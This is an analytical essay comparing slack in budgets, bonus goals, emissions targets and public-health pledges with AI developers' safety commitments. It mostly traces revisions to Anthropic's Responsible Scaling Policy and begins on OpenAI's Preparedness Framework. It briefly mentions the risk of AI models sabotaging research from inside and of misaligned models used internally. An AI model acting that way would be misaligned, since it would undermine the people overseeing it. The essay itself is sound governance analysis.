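In an experiment by Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988), subjects played subordinates who did a production task and helped set their own target. Some worked under a pay scheme that rewarded low targets, and others under one that paid most for an accurate target. The researchers also varied whether the superior knew how much the subordinate could produce.

When the superior knew what the subordinate could do, slack did not differ significantly between the two pay schemes. When only the subordinate knew, slack was significantly lower under the scheme that paid for accuracy. A reward for low targets therefore mattered mainly when the superior couldn't compare the target with what the subordinate could do. Outsiders who read an AI developer's promises usually don't know what the developer could do either.

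*Risk Preferences in Participative Budgeting* (1992) cites preliminary evidence from Young (1985) and Waller (1988) that risk-averse workers create more slack than risk-neutral ones. A risk-averse worker may lower her target in case she has a bad day, without wanting to mislead anyone. An AI developer might add a month to a deadline for the same reason, and an outsider would see only the later date, not the reason for it.

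Later experiments on honesty found that people often build less slack into their targets than would earn them the most. Concern for their reputation and a wish to be honest both restrain them. Concern for reputation restrains them less when their superior knows little, but the wish to be honest doesn't weaken in the same way. People seem to report less honestly when a colleague shares the gain, as is normal in a company, where a whole team benefits from an easy deadline.

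Jensen (2003) is more pessimistic. He argues that companies teach people to lie by punishing truthful budgets and rewarding false ones, and that this habit then spreads to other relationships at work. A short experiment can't test whether such a habit develops over years.

Slack can also disappear if people lose something by setting a low target. In the experiment reported in *Using budgets for performance evaluation*, slack vanished when superiors used budgets to allocate resources as well as to judge performance, so that anyone who asked for a low target risked getting fewer resources. Subordinates also worked harder and performed better. When budgets did not affect resources, showing co-workers one another's budgets and results reduced slack. An AI developer would face a similar trade-off if, for example, banks chose AI suppliers partly by how demanding the suppliers' safety promises were.

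Laboratory subjects play for modest sums and face no scrutiny from regulators or journalists. The experiments show that private knowledge and a reward for low targets can produce slack, but not how much slack real companies have.

### A pay scheme that rewards truthful targets

The scheme that pays most for an accurate target has the same form as the new Soviet bonus scheme that Weitzman analysed in 1976. A worker announces a target T and then produces X units. Her pay is:

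- bT + a(X − T) if she reaches the target;
- bT − c(T − X) if she falls short.

The worker earns b for each unit she promises and a for each unit she produces above that target, and loses c for each unit below it. The scheme works if a < b < c. Suppose a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, and the worker knows she will produce 10 units.

| Target | Pay for the target | Adjustment for the result | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
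| 8 | 16 | +2 | 18 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 12 | 24 | −6 | 18 |

If her target is below 10, raising it by one unit earns her 2 for the promise and costs her 1 in bonus for extra output, so she gains 1. Above 10, another unit earns her 2 but adds 3 to the penalty, so she loses 1. She therefore does best by truthfully setting her target at 10. She also has no reason to stop working when she reaches the target, because every further unit still earns her 1.

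The worker usually won't know her output in advance. With these numbers, raising the target by one unit gains her 1 if her output is higher than the target and loses her 1 if it is lower. She should therefore keep raising the target until she is as likely to miss it as to beat it. That best target is the median of her forecast, and a worker who always chooses it will miss half her targets.

In general, the worker's best target is one she has a (b − a)/(c − a) chance of missing. If the penalty c rises from 3 to 11, she chooses a lower target, and this chance falls from 50% to 10%. The scheme still elicits honest information from her, but readers need to know the penalty to interpret the target.

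The calculation assumes that the worker cares only about her average pay. Suppose her output is equally likely to be 8 or 12. A target of 8 pays her 16 or 20, and a target of 12 pays her 12 or 24. The average is 18 in both cases, but a risk-averse worker prefers the target of 8 because her pay varies less, so she promises 8 although her expected output is 10. Waller's experiment fits this reasoning, since the scheme reduced slack among risk-neutral subjects but not among risk-averse ones. The ratchet effect can also undermine the scheme if superiors use this year's target to set next year's pay.

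### Executives' bonus goals

Outside the laboratory, some of the best records of targets come from executives' bonus plans. Murphy (2000), in *Performance standards in incentive contracts*, distinguishes internal standards, such as a company's own budget, from external standards, such as its competitors' results. Managers' actions this year or last directly affect internal standards but have much less influence on external ones. The thresholds AI developers write for themselves are internal standards in this sense.

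Murphy found that companies with internal standards paid bonuses that varied less and were more likely to smooth their profits, as one would expect if executives kept their goals easy to meet. But companies tended to choose external standards when past results did not predict future ones well, so those with internal standards may have had steadier businesses to begin with.

A more direct test became possible when a rule that took effect in December 2006 required American companies to disclose more about their bonus plans. Kim and Yang (2010), in *Beating the Target*, studied the large American companies in the S&P 500 index over the next three years. They compared the earnings per share that a chief executive had to reach with analysts' forecasts from the first quarter of the same year.

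The bonus targets were only a few cents per share below the forecasts, and the difference was statistically significant only in the first two years. Kim and Yang estimate that the easier plans were worth an extra $30,000 to $60,000 to a chief executive with a salary of about $1 million. Companies with stronger corporate governance set higher targets, which suggests that stronger oversight by a board can limit how easy the targets are. An AI developer's board can also review safety targets, but it has no analysts' forecast to compare them with.

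Overall, 54% of the companies beat their earnings target. The figure was 74% in the first year, when the economy was strong, and 35% in the third, during a deep recession. An observer might have concluded that most targets were easy from the first year alone, or harsh from the third. An AI developer's record over a year or two could mislead in the same way, for example if a research breakthrough makes several promised projects easier than expected.

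Kim and Yang also describe the case of Richard Grasso, who chaired the New York Stock Exchange for more than eight years. The exchange beat his quantitative goals every year, by an average of 27%, and beat his qualitative goals, which he generally judged himself, by an average of 53%. The exchange may have done that well, but generous self-grading would produce the same pattern.

Bennett, Bettis and colleagues (2017), in *Compensation goals and firm performance*, tested whether results cluster just above bonus goals. The 2016 version of the paper covers 5,810 awards by 974 companies. Significantly more results fell just above the target than just below it. The bunching was strongest for earnings per share and for awards that depended on a single goal. It was absent for relative goals, such as outperforming competitors, where managers can't easily fine-tune the result because it also depends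 on what competitors do.

This bunching probably reflects companies adjusting their results more than setting easy targets. Companies just above their earnings goals had relied more on accounting adjustments and held back research spending more than companies just below. The median company missed its earnings target by about one cent per share, which would be surprising if most targets contained a lot of slack. Bennett and colleagues caution that their evidence isn't causal, and they can't rule out that some managers simply worked harder when they were close to the goal. If AI test scores clustered just on the safe side of a threshold, it would likewise be unclear whether developers had chosen a convenient threshold or influenced the score.

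The studies disagree about how past results affect later targets. Gopalan (2017), one of the researchers on the Bennett study, reports that good performance is strongly associated with higher targets afterwards, which is the condition for a ratchet effect. *Earnings Targets and Annual Bonus Incentives* (2012) finds that successful companies commonly lower the target after a miss but rarely raise it. Kim and Yang's results fall in between. On average, companies raised the target by about half a cent for each cent they had beaten it by, and cut it by about one cent for each cent they had missed it by. A company that beat its target by four cents one year and missed by four the next would end up with a target about two cents lower.

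### Company emissions targets

Climate targets are closer to AI safety commitments than bonus goals are, because companies announce them publicly and often face no formal penalty for missing them. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025.

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020. The data came from CDP, an organisation that collects companies' reports on their emissions and climate plans. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of those from the energy it bought. They counted a target as dropped if the company had not met it and stopped reporting on it before the final results were due, but continued to report to CDP.

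| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies that issued a press release about it | Companies with media coverage of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Dropped | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

Among companies that reported a final outcome, 88% had met their target. But when Jiang and colleagues used later emissions data to check dropped targets for absolute cuts, they found that 63.2% of those companies would have missed them. If the same share applied to all 320 companies that dropped their targets, the overall success rate would be about 72%. Anyone who judges AI developers only by the goals still listed on their websites could similarly overestimate how often they meet their goals.

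Some companies dropped a target because they had replaced it with a more ambitious one. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) cites Finnair, whose financial statements for 2020 did not mention its target for that year. The airline had new goals of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045. These may have been more demanding, but they also gave the company at least five more years before anyone could judge the result. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, since only 15% of the companies that dropped a target did so in 2020.

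Companies received more favourable media coverage and better scores from environmental rating agencies after announcing targets. When companies missed their targets, Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in media sentiment, ratings or share prices. Companies therefore have less reason to be cautious in setting these targets than in forecasting earnings. Ambitious targets were no more likely to fail than modest ones, so a missed target was not necessarily an ambitious one.

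The three companies whose missed targets attracted media coverage, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted the misses in their own sustainability reports. Around the time of the articles, shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx did about 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected. Two cases can't establish that the coverage caused this, but other companies could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to disclose a missed target. The researchers found 78 sustainability reports for companies that had missed targets, and only 26 of them acknowledged the miss.

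Targets disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less harmful to drop a target than to miss it, much as a company might change a promised date when the penalty for changing it is small. Another possible explanation is that companies elsewhere exaggerate their successes, since companies report their own outcomes.

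The study measures what happened to the targets but not how much slack they contained. The average target called for a cut of about 24%. A company could set such a target expecting its electricity supply to become clean enough to deliver the cut without further effort, and the study would still count the result as a success. To detect this kind of slack, researchers need to estimate what the company would have done without the target.

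### Pledges to improve public health

Evaluators of England's Public Health Responsibility Deal made such an estimate. The Department of Health launched the Deal in March 2011 as a partnership with businesses and other organisations. Members chose pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity or health at work, wrote delivery plans and reported their own progress. By April 2015 the Deal had 781 members.

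The evaluators read the delivery plans and judged whether the Deal had prompted each promised action. If a company wrote that it had been reducing the calories in its products for years, they classed the action as already happening. If it announced a new product change with a date, they classed the change as probably due to the Deal. Two researchers coded each plan independently and compared their judgements. *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015) reports the results for six food pledges, and *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues) reports the results for four alcohol pledges.

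| Pledges | Promised actions | Probably due to the Deal | Possibly due to the Deal | Already done or under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 312 | 26% | 37% | 37% |
| Alcohol | 432 | 11% | 24% | 65% |

Nearly half of the companies that signed the salt pledge planned to change their recipes, but the evaluators attributed none of these plans to the Deal. In 2007, the alcohol industry agreed with the government to print unit content, drinking guidelines and pregnancy warnings on its containers, and it had largely done so by the time companies promised much the same under the Deal. Participants interviewed for the wider evaluation also described pledges to do work they had begun or planned before joining.

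A pledge to cut the amount of alcohol on sale had more effect. The evaluators judged that 36% of these commitments were probably due to the Deal and another 43% possibly were. This pledge required a measurable change in the market, which may have made it harder to fulfil with earlier work. But companies mostly launched or promoted weaker drinks, which reduce drinking only if people buy them instead of stronger ones. Only 8% of the companies that reported measurable progress in 2014 had removed alcohol from existing products.

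The classification depends on judgement, but the evaluators tested it by comparing 27 alcohol plans that they had classed as containing nothing new with the companies' later progress reports. The reports supported the original judgement in 26 cases. The evaluators also took the plans at face value, so a company that presented old work as new would have made the Deal look more effective than it was. Other companies may have undersold their work by describing their plans poorly, which would have made the Deal look less effective.

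Progress reports were less informative. The share of members that submitted reports on the alcohol pledges fell from 92% in 2013 to 75% in 2014, and about 14% of the 2014 reports were identical to the previous year's.

The trade publication Just Food reported that Susan Jebb, who chaired the Deal's food network, welcomed the evaluation of the food pledges and remained optimistic about what the Deal could achieve. Promises to continue existing work can have some value, because they make it more embarrassing to stop. In a later, bleaker assessment, the evaluators Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) set out to explain the Deal's "lack of impact" in all four areas.

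The Responsibility Deal is the case that most resembles the voluntary commitments AI developers have made at summits and in agreements with governments. In both, companies decide how to carry out broadly worded promises and largely report on themselves. The emissions study is a better guide to goals with deadlines, which a developer can remove or replace before they fall due. Neither provides an estimate of slack in AI commitments. The Deal's hundreds of members chose pledges from a ready-made list, whereas about a dozen AI developers have written their own frameworks, and some are now legally required to follow them.

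The evaluators' method would be easier to apply to AI safety commitments than their percentages. It requires a record of what a developer was already doing when it made each promise, such as how much progress Anthropic had made on its two quickly met roadmap goals before it published them.

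## Changes to Anthropic's scaling policy, and the dispute over why

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It keeps old versions on its website and describes its revisions in a changelog, so outsiders can see how its promises changed. They can't compare each promise with what the company was already doing, as the evaluators of the Responsibility Deal could with companies' pledges. People inside and outside Anthropic disagree about whether it loosened some of its promises because it learned that they were badly designed or because it expected them to become inconvenient.

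### The first five versions

The table lists the main changes up to February 2026, each beside a model that Anthropic released around the same time. It mostly follows the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Tightening | Loosening | Clarification | Nearby model release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 19 September 2023 | First version | – | – | Claude 2, July 2023 |
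| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | New threshold for AI research; internal reports on abilities and safeguards | Tests every six months, not three; no fixed safety margin in tests; wider exception for competitors' conduct | Safety levels now describe safeguards, not models | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level in advance | Two AI research thresholds instead of one | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 |
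| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | – | Fewer insiders within the security standard | – | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Regular risk reports; new category for sabotage by AI systems | No commitment to pause; stronger security only a recommendation; no radiological or nuclear threshold | – | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |

The first policy required Anthropic's tests to include a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin. Version 2.0 replaced the margin with informal estimates of future progress. As with the three-month testing interval, Anthropic had missed a requirement and then relaxed it. It explained that the science of testing was too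 immature to determine how large the margin should be. This was presumably also true in 2023, so Anthropic had committed to a margin without knowing how large it should be.

Version 2.0 also widened an exception that became important later. The first policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. GovAI explains that the second version extended this to cases in which a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to invest heavily in making the case to the US government for regulation. Anthropic's changelog does not include this change among the eleven notable ones it describes in version 2.0.

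### The promise to define the next safety level

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define each of its numbered safety levels by the time it reached the level below, so it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A developer that has already built a more dangerous model has a strong reason to write lenient rules for it. Under the promise, Anthropic would have had to write the rules earlier, when it knew less about how burdensome they would be.

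In the changelog for version 2.1, Anthropic said it would not keep this commitment. It argued that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so the promise added unnecessary complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Just over seven weeks later, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards.

By then, Anthropic had described abilities that would call for ASL-4, such as substantially helping a moderately resourced state to develop weapons, but it had not described the safeguards in any detail. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) left them to "a future update". Under its new deadline, Anthropic would describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it, so the company could wait until it was about to build such a model.

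The argument about levels has some merit, because a model might cross a threshold for biology long before it crosses one for AI research. But Anthropic could have applied the early deadline to each danger separately, for example by promising to describe the safeguards for the higher weapons threshold before any model reached the lower one.

The change was easy to miss. On its web page about the policy, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider the thresholds, but not the promise it replaced. Anthropic disclosed the replacement only in the policy's changelog. Zhu found similar omissions across the industry.

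### The security change of May 2025

Version 2.2 took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and began applying the ASL-3 security standard. The standard requires strong protection against most attempts to steal a model's weights, including those by criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's employees. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, and all "sophisticated" insiders whether or not they worked for a state.

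A footnote defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore still covered employees who had no such access and couldn't request it, but it no longer covered the people best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic argued that this made little difference to the dangers the standard was designed for. It thought someone was more likely to find a jailbreak that worked on every question, which could give many novices help with weapons, than to steal the model's weights. It also said that few employees could steal them. For models that can do AI research, the company mainly worried that the models might sabotage its work from inside, which doesn't require theft.

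Critics replied that a model stolen for commercial reasons could spread to people who wanted weapons. A less careful developer could also use a stolen model to speed up its own research. The standard has to be adequate until a model reaches the next threshold, so it must protect models considerably more capable than Claude Opus 4. Hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own staff from stealing a model may not be able to stop criminals either. How much the change loosened the standard depends on how many employees had access to the relevant systems, which outsiders didn't know.

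Some critics suspected that Anthropic's security had not met the old requirements and that the company changed them to avoid breaking its policy. Anthropic could also have complied for a few weeks through interim measures that were too expensive to continue, since the policy allowed such measures if they gave the same level of assurance. To settle the question, an outsider would need to know what security the company had in place when it decided that the model required ASL-3.

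Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3.0, has since said that staff understood the standard differently. Some thought it required protection against technically skilled colleagues with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it excluded such colleagues, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably meets this lower standard even without its limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which were one of its main security projects.

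If employees disagreed about what the standard meant, Anthropic had a good reason to clarify it. But Karnofsky's account also suggests that the company could probably have met the clarified standard with less work than it did. Anthropic built the extra protection anyway, so the easier target did not lead directly to weaker security.

The timing was probably not a coincidence. Claude Opus 4 came out 611 days after the first policy took effect, and a change on a random day in that period would have had about a 1.3% chance of falling in the last eight days. But employees preparing to apply a standard are likely to find problems with it, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic expected to miss its target.

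### The end of the commitment to pause

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to act if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not provide. If interim measures were also inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic summarized this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

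Version 3.0 removed these rules. For each dangerous ability, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the company's own plans in one column and recommendations for the whole industry in another. The company expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but it won't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's own plans can differ considerably from what it recommends to the industry. If a model could help a well-funded team of experts create a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, study the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers. It recommends that the industry make even well-funded attackers unlikely to steal the model or reliably get past its restrictions. This would probably require SL4, a security level defined by the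 research organisation RAND. GovAI describes SL4 as protection against theft by states and equates it with the ASL-4 security standard in Anthropic's old policy. Anthropic thus now recommends to the whole industry a safeguard that it had previously promised to adopt itself.

GovAI also found that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. The ASL-3 protections remained, and the company promised to maintain or improve them. It weakened only its commitment to stronger safeguards for future models.

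This makes the remaining commitments easier to meet. Anthropic describes its own plans as "those which we expect to achieve regardless of what any other company does". The firmest is to maintain protections it already had. Anthropic can beat that target, though the promise could still discourage it from removing the protections later. The document still includes the more demanding standards, but Anthropic no longer breaks a promise by missing them.

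In exchange, version 3.0 requires a Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of non-binding safety goals. The reports cover all models that Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally. In each report, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much of the danger anyway, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. An outside review is compulsory only if a report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

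### The appendix on competitors

Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay a model in some circumstances. An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
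| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Delay as needed until Anthropic's own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

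Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to build such a model, and only one of the competitors can show that its model is safe. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not every competitor has strong safeguards, so neither commitment to delay applies. Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because of a similar situation, in which careful developers would fall behind careless ones.

A lack of information also makes delay less likely. Both commitments to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. Under the old policy, it started with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. As GovAI points out, Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

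Karnofsky regards the appendix as a statement of intentions and doesn't think it solves the problem of coordinating with competitors. He argues that Anthropic can't know enough about competitors' models and safeguards to promise more. If it promised to pause whenever it lacked proof that competitors were being careful, he says, it might have to make a damaging pause that nobody thought useful.

### Revisions since February 2026

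Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic may pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover; new wording for the AI research threshold | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightening |
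| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Duty to disclose when a public report has redactions | Tightening |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Full reports for at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; narrower AI research threshold | Loosening |

In version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic added a sentence saying it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when the appendix doesn't require a pause. Anthropic was responding to readers who had found the earlier wording unclear. The new sentence doesn't restore the old commitment, because Anthropic can consider a pause and decide against it.

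The change to the weapons threshold in version 3.3 is hard to classify. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a team cause damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Now it must be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise need, from designing the weapon to releasing it. This is a harder test, but the potential damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic says the new definition better reflects the threat it is worried about.

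### Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0

Anthropic mainly argued that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

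The problem predated 2023, and the exceptions in earlier versions of the policy show that Anthropic had thought about it. Anthropic says it had expected more help from governments. It had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to require safeguards too. Instead, governments acted slowly, and the political climate shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

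The evidence was also less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The company installed the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but it could not use such uncertain evidence to persuade others to do the same.

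Anthropic also thought it might not be able to meet the higher safety levels alone. It cites RAND's judgement that SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. However, the new policy mostly recommends security at around SL4, one level lower. RAND's judgement about SL5 doesn't show that SL4 was unachievable, though the old policy left open whether its highest threshold would need more than ASL-4 security.

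Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve", but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Instead, it kept the demanding standards as recommendations and committed itself only to what it thought it could achieve. Outsiders can at least see the gap between its recommendations and its commitments, which would have been harder if Anthropic had quietly written a weak definition of ASL-4.

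### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky gives more weight to the old policy's effects inside the company. He thinks the policy worked well when a goal was ambitious but achievable. Making models more resistant to jailbreaks required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts Anthropic would have got as far without a public commitment.

Preparing for ASL-4 was different. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights against states by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could try projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement didn't come into force soon.

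He also says that Anthropic was under enormous pressure to conclude that its models had not crossed the higher thresholds, because admitting otherwise could have seriously damaged the company. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but he is describing from the inside an incentive that outsiders usually have to infer. Removing the severe consequence of crossing a threshold reduces the temptation to test or grade models leniently, but it also removes much of the threshold's purpose.

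Karnofsky began pushing for the new approach in February 2025, a year before version 3.0. He denies that a sudden increase in danger or a recent disappointment over regulation prompted the revision, and says it mainly corrects design flaws. He thinks a company that makes rigid promises about a fast-changing technology will sometimes have to choose between breaking them and doing something unhelpful. He also thinks that staff who consider a requirement unreasonable tend to satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose.

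### What the critics object to

Many critics accept that the old policy was unworkable but object to how Anthropic had presented it. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz collects their arguments in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In an earlier exchange he cites, someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the document.

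Hubinger has since defended this reply, saying he meant that the text stated where the limits were, not that Anthropic would never change them. This is a fair reading of his words, and every version of the policy allowed for revisions. But a promise to pause under certain conditions gives little assurance if the company can remove the conditions when they become burdensome.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He also recalls employees saying they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. He says Karnofsky's comments to him were more cautious. These are one critic's memories of private conversations, but GovAI also concludes that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. Karnofsky accepts that the company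 was responsible for that impression.

Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy and should never have published it. He still wants people to hold the company accountable, because it benefited from the promise. Employees could use the policy to justify working at a company in the AI race, and critics had less reason to object. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting that it would not keep its commitments, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. He expects this to make future agreements between companies and governments harder.

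The dispute about the May 2025 change concerns timing. Some critics argue that a company should not substantially weaken a rule just before applying it, even if the new rule is better. Publishing a policy lets outsiders object before a decision is made, but not if the company changes the policy at the last minute. Defenders reply that a voluntary policy records a company's current judgement, which will often be best informed when the danger is close. Both sides could accept a fixed period for public comment. Version 3.0 contains no such period and requires Anthropic only to publish changes on or before the day they take effect.

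GovAI's reviewers first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They say Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused when necessary, kept it and used the exception for competitors, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, partly because the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much danger its own models added. But they think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. They also worry that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent.

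### Learning or lowering the target

The three main loosenings differ in when they came, how openly Anthropic announced them and what it offered instead.

| Dropped text | Timing | Notice | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to define the next level | 52 days before the first use of ASL-3 | In the changelog but not in the web page's summary | Review of all thresholds at each upgrade; a later deadline for describing safeguards |
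| Protection against more kinds of insider | 8 days before the first use of ASL-3 | On the web page and in the changelog, as a "minor revision" | General promise to improve protections in preparation for higher levels |
| Commitment to pause | Before Anthropic judged that any model required ASL-4 | Prominent announcement with reasons, on the day it took effect | Risk Reports, non-binding goals and the appendix on competitors |

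The security change best fits the pattern of a lowered target. It came just before the standard applied, it made the standard easier to meet, and Anthropic offered little in return. But the company published its reasons, and critics have no direct evidence that it would otherwise have broken its policy. Their case would be much stronger if internal records showed that a security review had failed before Anthropic drafted the new footnote.

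The end of the pause commitment looks less like a last-minute change made to avoid breaking it. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had admitted how hard it was to rule out that a model had crossed the lower threshold for AI research. But crossing that threshold would have required only ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks. The more demanding requirements did not yet apply. Anthropic could have waited longer, and both Karnofsky and Mowshowitz think an early, open revision was better than a late one.

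An early revision can be strategic, because it comes before anyone can observe a failure. Anthropic also received credit for its 2023 promise years before the most demanding parts could have applied. But an honest developer that overestimated governments' willingness to act would have left much the same record.

The successive versions also resemble a walk-down. Anthropic first promised to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3, then to describe the safeguards before reaching the next threshold, and finally stopped listing safeguards for future levels. It widened the exception for competitors from an extreme emergency to cases where a competitor lacked equivalent safeguards, and in version 3.0 it promised the stronger safeguards only if competitors' conduct called for them. A company that was only correcting random errors would probably have found that some of its promises about future models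 were too weak. Anthropic did add thresholds, reports and outside oversight, but the main changes to the promises that could have stopped it from training or releasing a model all weakened them.

According to Karnofsky, these promises began too high because the people who wrote them asked what would make the risk low, not what the company could achieve. If he is right, a series of loosenings would be unsurprising even without any intent to mislead, and Anthropic's original targets were not easy. The policy is therefore better evidence that a developer will loosen a demanding promise before having to keep it than that it chose an easy one at the start.

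## Changes to the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Karnofsky says Anthropic loosened its promises because its first ones were too ambitious. If other developers loosened their promises too, the cause is probably more general. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have revised their frameworks, and Meta's framework has a threshold that can become harder to reach without any revision.

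### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act on their own. OpenAI rated each as low, medium, high, or critical. On 15 April 2025 it replaced the beta with version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which applies only two levels, High and Critical, to three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

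| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Only at "medium" risk or below, after safeguards | Allowed at High if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Unclear |
| Persuasion | Full category | Left to terms of service and monitoring | Loosening |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Full category | Research only | Loosening |
| Fine-tuned models | Tests required | Tests no longer required | Loosening |
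| Rivals' releases | No provision | "we may adjust our requirements" | Loosening |
| Misaligned models inside the company | One sentence on alignment | Prominent treatment | Tightening |
| Reports on safeguards | None | Safeguards Reports alongside Capabilities Reports | Tightening |

OpenAI's old release rule limited the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if it judged that safeguards had brought the risk down to medium. The change to this rule attracted attention because it sounded large. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had said it would not release a model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones. Both the old and new rules depend on OpenAI's own judgement of its safeguards.

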